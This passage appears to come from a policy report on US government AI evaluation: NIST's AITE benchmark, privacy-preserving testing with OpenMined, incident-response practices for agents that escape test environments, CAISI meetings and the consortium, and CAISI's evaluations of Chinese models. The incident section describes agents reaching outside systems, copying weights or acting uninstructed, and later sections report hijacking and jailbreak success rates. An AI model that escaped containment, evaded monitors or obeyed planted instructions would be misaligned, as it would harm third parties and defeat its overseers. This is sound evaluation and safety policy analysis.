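AITE will grow in four phases. In the first, NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it works out how to deal with outside partners. In the second, it adds a small number and concentrates on variety, such as new subjects and types of data. The third phase is rapid growth, and the fourth is long-term growth as needs change. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and a fully automatic process. It has set no dates for the phases, whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part.

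The benefits agency could one day become a data provider. It would supply its 300 closed claims and learn how well various models summarise them, without hiring anyone to run the test. For now, all the tasks involve images, and NIST is still preparing to handle sensitive government data at scale. The agency would also learn only about the models submitted. Participation is voluntary and NIST publishes the names, so a developer who expects a poor result has a good reason not to take part.

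AITE also does not solve the elicitation problem, because its quantum-dot test gives every model the same fixed prompt. NIST adds in its *FAQs* that good results on AITE's few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new tasks.

### The cost of secrecy

As is usual with private benchmarks, nobody outside NIST and its data providers can check AITE's questions or answer keys for faults.

The genome score, for example, may reflect a model that is bad at the task, an unclear prompt, or errors in the answer key. Anyone with access to the images could probably find out which in an afternoon, but an outsider has to trust that NIST has checked. A developer with a disappointing score cannot see which items the model got wrong.

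NIST does take precautions. For the quantum-dot test, an algorithm based on established physics produced the answer key, and four specialists independently inspected the labelled diagrams. Outsiders can also use the published specifications to criticise a test's design, though not its contents.

If NIST also published 60 of the 641 quantum-dot images and stopped using them for scoring, outsiders could check the quality of the labels, and the margin of error would grow by only about 5%. NIST could also let independent reviewers see the full set in confidence, or publish old questions once it had replaced them. These options work less well for medical or benefits records, which NIST could not publish however old they were.

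Keeping test data secret also gives less protection as the test is reused. A developer who submits ten equally good versions of a model will get ten slightly different scores, and the highest could be inflated by luck by as much as one and a half standard errors on average. NIST's policy of posting results for all submitted systems is a sensible defence, because readers can see the other nine scores.

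The AI Security Institute and the EvalEval Coalition are working on openness instead, so that outsiders can reproduce benchmark results (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*). A government that relies on test results probably needs both open benchmarks to check the methods and secret ones to check that models have not simply memorised the answers.

### Testing without sharing data

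AITE requires data owners to give NIST their data, and some will refuse or have no legal right to. On 27 March 2026, CAISI announced an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with data that people cannot share. The agreement is a CRADA, a cooperative research and development agreement between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says CAISI and OpenMined will study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential.

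They will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing it or getting a copy, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Researchers usually send their analysis to whoever holds the data. Suppose a university wants to test a model on the benefits agency's closed claims. The agency gives the researchers invented claims in the same format, which they use to write their test. They then send the code to the agency, whose staff check it, run it on the real claims and return only the final score.

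This is fairly simple if the agency can run the model itself. It is harder if the developer will not share the model and the agency will not share the claims. The two sides then need a way to run the model on the claims without either seeing what the other supplied. One option is a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that even the computer's owner cannot read. Another is to run the model on encrypted data, which is still very slow for large models. NIST has not specified which method CAISI will use in such cases.

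Even if it works perfectly, a system of this kind has two weaknesses. First, results can reveal data. If researchers may request a score for any group of claims, they can request one for a single claim, so the agency has to set a minimum group size. Second, evaluators cannot read the raw material. The National Fair Housing Alliance found invented content and a faulty prompt template only by checking its test data by hand. In a system like this, agency staff have to do that checking for the researchers.

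The agreement covers research, and the announcement included no completed evaluation. NIST expects the work to contribute to voluntary standards and to studies of how much AI raises productivity. The productivity studies seem especially promising, because companies rarely want to give outsiders detailed records of their employees' work.

### Securing the test environment

All of these arrangements assume that a model under test stays inside its test environment. Several times in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems. Such an escape can harm people who have nothing to do with the test, ruin the result if the agent finds the answers, and expose the confidential data that the facility was meant to protect.

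Tests of dangerous abilities carry the most risk. The tester often uses an unreleased model, removes some of its safeguards to see what it can do, gives it hacking tools and lets it work for hours. A small mistake in the network settings may then be enough for the model to attack a real target instead of a practice one.

On 16 October 2026, CAISI and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.) The practices follow the stages of an incident:

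| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitors themselves. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the damage and shut the activity down. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

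Under the advice on preparation, a laboratory testing whether an agent can break into a practice server, for example, should give the agent only the access it needs, on a machine that staff will discard afterwards. The agent should be able to reach only a short list of approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor. Its instructions should state which targets are allowed. Staff should also look for ways the agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored, and they need a fast way to stop everything.

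The three agencies recommend that engineers expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, which changes how engineers should think about the other recommendations. In ordinary computer security, an obscure configuration error might go unnoticed for years, but an agent working overnight to complete its task may find it before morning, even though nobody told it to look. The agencies also want laboratories to attack their own controls before relying on them, but to use AI for this only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

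The agencies had to define a new kind of event, the *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An AI system causes a control incident, whereas a normal cybersecurity incident is one that harms a computer system. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into a company's network, but an agent would also cause a control incident by making an unauthorised payment or moving a robot arm without permission. If an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies would not treat the agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident.

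They also define a *near-miss*, where no incident happened but one was reasonably foreseeable. Recording these reveals weak controls before anyone gets hurt. The boundary between a near-miss and an incident could be hard to apply. If an agent ignores its instructions and tries to contact an outside server, and the gateway blocks it, a laboratory could call that a near-miss because nothing got out. But the definition of an incident covers breaches of the operator's policies as well as its technical barriers, and the agent did breach a policy.

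The word "uninstructed" could cause similar arguments. Suppose a tester tells an agent to attack a server but gives it a real company's address by mistake. The attack might not count as a control incident, because the agent did what it was told. However, the agencies list exploiting a misconfiguration that people introduced as a possible control incident, which suggests that human error does not automatically excuse the agent. A laboratory could still use the ambiguity to report fewer incidents.

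The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) criticizes how the practices handle reporting and argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. One practice does cover working with affected parties, and another recommends a channel through which outsiders can report problems to the laboratory. But a company under attack would probably see an ordinary break-in and not know which laboratory to contact. It would depend on the laboratory to notice the attack and to report it voluntarily, which could be embarrassing or expensive.

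Laboratories also have no common scale for how serious an incident is. The agencies list a shared system as future work and tell laboratories to set their own severity scores. Until a shared system exists, two laboratories could rate the same event quite differently, which would make their reports hard for the government to compare.

This work responds to a different chapter of the AI Action Plan, on preparing for failures of AI systems. Raunak and Cihon presented that chapter's request in *AI Incident Management* (2026) at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which drew more than 400 participants. According to NIST's 2 November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the institute's next steps include updating its general guide to cybersecurity incidents, exploring new resources for developers, and clarifying what developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users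 should each do when something goes wrong.

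## Meetings, the NIST AI Consortium and international exchange

The AI Action Plan's evaluations chapter calls for CAISI to convene federal agencies and the research community at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building AI evaluations. NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents drew a large crowd, but it was not this kind of meeting.

Agencies would benefit from such meetings. Government auditors found that staff at Veterans Affairs and FEMA learned useful lessons from testing AI but did not write them down. The staff could easily have shared those lessons with colleagues from other agencies at an afternoon meeting.

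### The twice-yearly meetings

The table compares the main public events since the plan came out with the four conditions.

| Event | Convener | Participants | Subject | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego meeting, December 2025 | CAISI | Foreign government institutes, industry, technical organisations | Automated evaluations | NIST mentions no federal agency besides CAISI |
| Two webinars, March and April 2026 | ITL | Anyone who registered | AI standards; tools for checking AI agents | CAISI did not convene them, and only one was about evaluation |
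| Online workshops planned for April 2026 | CAISI and OSTP | Healthcare, finance and education specialists | Barriers to adopting AI | Different subject |
| Incident workshop, May 2026 | NIST | More than 400 people | Responding to AI failures | Different subject |
| Seoul meeting, July 2026 | An international network | Government institutes, industry, civil society | Evaluation practice, including for agents | CAISI did not convene it |

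The San Diego meeting comes closest. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI hosted it alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, to identify best practices and open questions. But NIST links CAISI's work with the network to a different part of the plan, on promoting American values abroad and countering authoritarian influence.

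In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed only the two ITL webinars under the meetings action. The slide quotes the action but replaces the words about frequency, CAISI and who should attend with an ellipsis. The omitted words include the conditions that the webinars do not meet, though NIST may have cut them to save space.

More than 1,700 people registered for the March webinar, which explained how international AI standards are made and what NIST contributes to them. The April webinar, with over 1,000 registrants, was closer to what was requested in the plan. Its subject was the probes that check an AI-written report against its sources. Afterwards, NIST invited engineers and compliance officers to send their measurement problems and examples of where such tools would be most useful.

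Webinars are a good way to tell a thousand people about a new method and collect their questions, but working meetings are better for finding out why a test failed. If the benefits agency's caseworkers disagreed with its automatic marking on 30 of 150 summaries, staff could show ten of those summaries to people from other agencies and universities, who might recognise the fault because they had made the same mistake. Participants could also speak more frankly, since few agencies would describe a failed test at a public webinar.

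CAISI was already running workshops before the plan came out. In January 2025, it and other NIST staff held one for about 140 experts on the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers and databases. Participants suggested several ways to classify these tools, including by what they do, and NIST published the lessons. A shared vocabulary could help developers tell customers what an agent can do and help outside researchers report flaws. CAISI's three workshops on monitoring followed that spring, with separate sessions for federal staff and outside experts.

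Researchers also meet without CAISI. Evaluating Evaluations' *Evaluating AI in Practice* (2025) advertised a full-day workshop in San Diego on 8 December 2025, co-hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of California, San Diego. Its subjects included methods for measuring uncertainty and combining results, and 121 people attended. The Brookings Institution, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley have begun a series on evaluating AI agents. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* reports that there is no consensus even on what an "AI agent" is. CAISI could add a regular place for researchers to compare methods with the agencies that have to test AI systems and deal with the consequences.

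No public event since July 2025 meets all the conditions if they are read strictly, though on a generous reading CAISI could count the San Diego event and the April webinar as two meetings in the plan's first year. CAISI may also have held private meetings, but agencies and researchers who were not invited could not learn from them.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI leads one group in which federal agencies work together on evaluations, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. It began in November 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Their representatives included the NSA for Defense, ten national laboratories for Energy, and CISA for Homeland Security.

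By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. Their work covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members contribute specialists and equipment, and they jointly develop new tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises.

This arrangement suits dangerous subjects. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, CAISI needs people who know which steps are difficult and are allowed to discuss them. The Energy Department's laboratories employ such people, but they may know little about how to get a model to perform at its best, so neither they nor CAISI could design a good test alone.

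TRAINS cannot replace the meetings in the plan because it does not include the research community. It partly aims to pass findings to the government's national security agencies, and NIST counts it towards a separate action on national security testing. The members NIST has named are mostly security and science bodies. A benefits agency would have little reason to join, and its caseworkers would not need most of what the group knows.

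Secrecy prevents anyone outside TRAINS from checking a test on nerve agents for faults, but such a test should stay secret. Many of the group's lessons probably don't need to be, such as how many attempts to allow or how to check automatic marking. CAISI could present those at an open meeting without revealing any test questions.

### The NIST AI Consortium

The NIST AI Consortium is much larger and more open. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and it began work in January 2024. More than 280 organisations had taken part under that name by 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it and invited new members, ten months after the plan came out. The consortium will continue some of its earlier work, but it will concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and will promote American AI.

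NIST divided the work among six task groups:

| Task group | What NIST expects from it |
|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | An early draft of a standard for checking that a system meets its requirements and suits its use |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA programme |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranked list of gaps, barriers and open questions in evaluation science |
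| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Ways to reduce misinformation, data leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| AI Documentation Cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on measurement in these fields (a restart of an earlier group) |

Documentation cards could be the most useful of these to an ordinary agency. If every vendor used the same template to describe its tests, a purchasing officer could see at once that one bidder allowed ten attempts per question and another allowed one. The methods group's use is less obvious, because researchers have already published long lists of what evaluation lacks. Its list would add something if it ranked the problems in the order funders should address them. BENGAL is a joint effort with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research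 funder, and is mainly meant to help intelligence analysts use language models. None of the six groups is assigned to write ready-made tests for common government tasks, which agencies without data scientists probably need most.

Any organisation with relevant expertise, data or models can apply to join the consortium, including foreign ones, but individuals cannot. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explains that NIST screens applicants, who then sign a CRADA, the same type of research agreement that CAISI has with OpenMined. The agreement must name every person who will contribute, even informally or for a short time. A member that wants to bring in a statistician for one meeting must therefore have the agreement amended first. NIST has set no deadline for applications and accepts qualified organisations in the order they apply.

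In the FAQs, from late July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026". There is little public evidence of what happened next. NIST updated the membership terms and the list of members on 20 October, but it does not appear to have announced a meeting or published anything from the six groups by early December. The terms now describe the consortium's subject as "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. NIST says members will receive the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, so the groups may be active without the public knowing.

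Secrecy was already a problem under the consortium's old name. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is a fair description of its routine work, but at least two of its workshops led to public documents. One was the January 2025 meeting on agents' tools, and the other was a session with 157 participants that contributed to CAISI's report on monitoring.

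The October list has about 190 entries, compared with the earlier total of more than 280. Some universities seem to be listed twice. NIST does not explain the difference between the totals. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, so some may have declined, missed the message or still been negotiating. The remaining members include most of the leading American AI developers, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, the tractor maker Deere and the New York Public Library. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which criticised CAISI's draft benchmark guide, also remains a member. But the list includes only one federal agency, CISA, so consortium meetings are unlikely to bring many agencies together with researchers.

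The amended agreement also restricts members' public statements about the consortium. Members may use one approved paragraph, which says they are collaborating with NIST on measurement science and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. The FAQs add, "Any further public statements should not be made," and warn that NIST will take "appropriate action" if members go beyond the text. Members may repost announcements on social media only if NIST published them first. A member planning an opinion article should send NIST the draft for its public affairs office to review and clear.

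NIST has a good reason for some of this, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as proof that the government had approved its chatbot. But a ban on claiming endorsement would prevent that, and the actual rule covers much more. A university researcher who thought a task group was about to recommend a poor test could object inside the group but apparently could not tell anyone else. It is unclear from the FAQs whether the rule on opinion articles applies to everything a member writes about AI or only to articles about the consortium. The narrower reading is more plausible because the rest of the guidance concerns the consortium, but a cautious legal department might assume the broader one.

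### How a zero draft becomes a standard

NIST publishes guides but does not issue international AI standards by itself. Standards bodies define a standard as a document that participants agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. Much of this work for AI takes place in SC 42, a joint committee of the international organisations ISO and IEC. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) describes government agencies as one set of participants among many.

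People involved in AI standards have told NIST that they need some of them as soon as possible, and also that a much wider range of experts should help write them. These aims conflict, because consulting more people usually takes longer. Zero drafts are NIST's attempt to do both, by collecting most of the advice before a committee starts work. The process has four steps:

1. NIST chooses a topic and narrows it down.
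2. It publishes a short concept note or outline.
3. It publishes a full draft.
4. It submits an advanced version to a standards body through the usual procedures.

People can comment throughout by email or at listening sessions, and the consortium also gives advice. A small testing company that cannot afford to send someone to years of committee meetings can still point out that a definition makes no sense.

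NIST offered four topics and is working on two of them, TEVV and the documentation of datasets and models. It has not started drafts on synthetic content or on the basic terms for AI systems. As of March 2026, it had published outlines for both active topics and was writing the full text. It still had to finish the drafts, take another round of comments and submit them to the standards body, which would then follow its own process. The standards body can rewrite or reject a zero draft, and companies can ignore the finished standard unless a law or contract requires it.

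NIST also ranks subjects by how ready they are for standards. It considers testing methods and metrics urgent and ready, but thinks test datasets need more scientific work first. This order makes sense because a standard can take years to agree on, and test questions go out of date faster than methods.

SC 42 already has a series on testing AI, including two parts on red-teaming, and NIST staff contribute to it. A TEVV standard would have to fit with that series, or testers could have two sets of instructions for the same job.

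### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI. The US institute that became CAISI founded it in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, in its first joint exercise. Members wanted to compare their methods and see where they differed, not to reach new conclusions about the model's safety. They later met in San Diego, where they dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

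In San Diego, members also agreed on eight broad principles, which the AI Security Institute published in February 2026. Several concern communication. For example, evaluators should describe each test separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. A strict template makes reports easier to compare, but one designed for a maths test would leave out much of what matters in a cyberattack test.

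The network finished its first guide, on automated evaluation of language models, in time for its July meeting in Seoul. The guide is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. It assumes they will use existing tests and does not explain how to build new ones, although the AI Action Plan made building evaluations the subject of CAISI's meetings. The guide also leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices apply to AI agents, but it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents.

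Suppose the benefits agency hires a small company to test the model behind its chatbot on a public benchmark. The company sets its objectives and checks the questions much as NIST's draft recommends, then does a small run to catch errors before paying for the full one. It records all of the model's answers and the automatic marker's decisions, along with the model version, the settings and the firm whose computers ran the model.

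That last item matters because two firms can offer nominally the same model with different abilities. One may have compressed it to save memory or limited how much text it can read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. It suggests using the exploratory questions for this, but also suggests having only about two to five of them. If the developer reports 85% and a damaged copy would score 60%, the company should expect about four correct answers out of five from an intact model and three from the damaged one. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the company would need many more questions to detect anything but a severe fault.

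The guide's advice to reserve 20–30% of the questions for the final score has a similar drawback. With 200 questions and a chatbot that answers 70% correctly, one try at each question gives a margin of error of about six points. If the company uses most of the questions to adjust its prompts and keeps only 40 to 60 for the final test, the margin grows to 12 to 14 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions reserved matters more than the share. A company with a small test should probably adjust its prompts on fewer questions or on a different benchmark.

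The network still has not decided whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, or which steps a tester with little money may skip. Those are the questions a small company is most likely to ask. Members had agreed in San Diego that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another. The July guide includes no practice for this, so it would not help the benefits agency test its chatbot in Spanish.

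Individual members have tried to answer some of the questions from San Diego. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's ISED, is part of a series that also includes posts from France, Singapore and the EU. The Singaporean post covers how to test a whole system instead of only the model inside it. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, testers should recreate realistic conditions, measure both the result and how the system reached it, and combine fixed rules, AI graders and human judgement.

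The United States has influenced the guide mainly through CAISI's publications. The network builds on NIST's draft benchmark guide and refers readers to CAISI's work on cheating by AI agents and to a paper by CAISI and the AI Security Institute on analysing test records. In return, American evaluators get advice that institutes in nine other places have reviewed, which should make it easier for foreign buyers to accept the evaluators' results. CAISI has said it will use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for sound measurement.

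It now does so as one of ten members, and the UK leads the work on guidance. The network plans to write about AI agents next, and CAISI has relevant experience from its hijacking tests.

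## CAISI's own tests of AI models

CAISI tests AI models and advises others on testing. The AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and it published six evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. All six concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and American models appear mainly for comparison. CAISI also tests American models under voluntary agreements, but since June 2026 it has faced limits on what it can publish, so the six reports are the main public evidence of how well it tests models.

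### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

The table gives some of the scores, in percent, that CAISI published that December in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

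| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking-contest puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |

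DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model by 34 points on Cybench but by one point on MMLU-Pro. On six of the eight benchmarks it beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the list that a company could download and run itself. DeepSeek therefore lagged behind the best commercial American models but was mostly ahead of its closest American substitute.

The security gaps were larger. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The announcement gave only this ratio, so the actual rates could have been 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated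 four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

When Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the results, he said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported his warning along with the findings. But tests of three models from one company are weak evidence about foreign AI in general. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such statements and include several results that favour the Chinese models.

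### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. It covered nine benchmarks in five fields, with these scores:

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
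| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI tried to keep developers from seeing two of these tests. It built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and has not released the tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, it used a "semi-private" set of puzzles that only a few outside companies may have seen.

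CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud computers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a damaged copy or a configuration error. For the agent tests, it used the same simple scaffold for every model.

Each agent also had a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including text the agent rereads, at a further 2%. For example, an agent that writes 400,000 tokens, reads 600,000 new ones and processes 20 million input tokens in total uses 400,000 + 138,000 + 400,000 = 938,000 weighted tokens. The limit was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified.

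V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out what customers pay for failed attempts.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI's main finding was that V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. It calculated this in five steps:

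1. **Collect results.** CAISI assembled the scores of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older models and tests.
2. **Estimate ability and difficulty together.** It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), and found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. This is the simplest form of item response theory.
3. **Balance the fields.** Each of the five fields counted equally, as did each benchmark within a field.
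4. **Rescale.** CAISI converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro got 800, GPT-5.4 mini 749, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260.
5. **Convert points to months.** It plotted the ratings against release dates and fitted one line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The American line ran roughly eight months ahead. V4 Pro also performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

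The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

V4 Pro's rating has a 95% margin of ±28 points. If the American frontier rose from about 800 to 1,260 in those eight months, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. The margin covers only the uncertainty in the rating on these benchmarks, not the choice of benchmarks, which matters much more. CAISI gave no margin for the eight-month figure.

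A single rating also hides differences between subjects. V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within five points on two more, but it trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A company would see almost no gap between the two models on science questions, but a large one when moving old software to a new language.

### Why other methods give other gaps

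DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old, but it chose the benchmarks for that comparison. CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. This is a good defence against cherry-picking, but it does not show that the set is the right one.

Contamination could explain part of the difference, since two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst relative to Opus 4.6 were the ones developers were least likely to have seen. It cannot easily explain the result on the third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public. That test and PortBench require long tasks that use tools, so V4 Pro may have been worse at such tasks.

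The benchmark weights also affect the result. ARC-AGI-2 was V4 Pro's only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three maths tests combined. If CAISI had weighted all nine benchmarks equally, the maths tests together would have counted three times as much as ARC-AGI-2, and V4 Pro would probably have looked closer to the frontier.

The estimated gap can also change when only one field is considered. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that V4 Pro and a later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, perform like closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's method produced similar estimates for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025, while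 its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

CAISI also chose to give the models equal budgets of weighted tokens, but a buyer usually has a fixed amount of money. Equal spending would give a cheaper model more attempts or more time to work, which could narrow the gap.

### What changed in later reports

CAISI changed its methods with almost every report.

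| Report | Matter covered | Main change in method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, September 2025 | Ability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Starting point |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Ability, censorship, adoption | More censorship questions, asked in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Ability, cost | One combined rating and a gap in months |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Ability, security, safeguards | Standard errors for each score and a separate cyber rating |
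| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Cyber ability | Joint testing with the UK, including a simulated company network |

The last three reports in the table omit the censorship test, although the AI Action Plan calls for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship. In the December results, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the problem.

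CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most detailed of the 2026 reports, compares the developer's claims with CAISI's results. The Chinese company Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI also designed its test of agent hijacking carefully. It used 31 public attacks, four malicious goals and three places to hide an attack: emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, goal and hiding place, CAISI picked the attack that worked best on one set of cases and measured its success on another. If it had used the same cases for both, luck would have made the attacks look stronger. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used its automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted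 longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten practical tasks that involved building an exploit. Testing it on the 30 requests alone would have made the model look much safer than it was. CAISI adds that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

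A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its planned open-weight release. The test was a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path to the goal, so a success shows only that a model could attack a small, weakly defended company after someone had given it initial access.

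The two institutes could run only a few tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it. Its overall cyber rating comes from one benchmark, ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The institutes acknowledged that this rating was less certain than those of other models.

On 17 September CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. In the paper's own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

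### Agents that cheat

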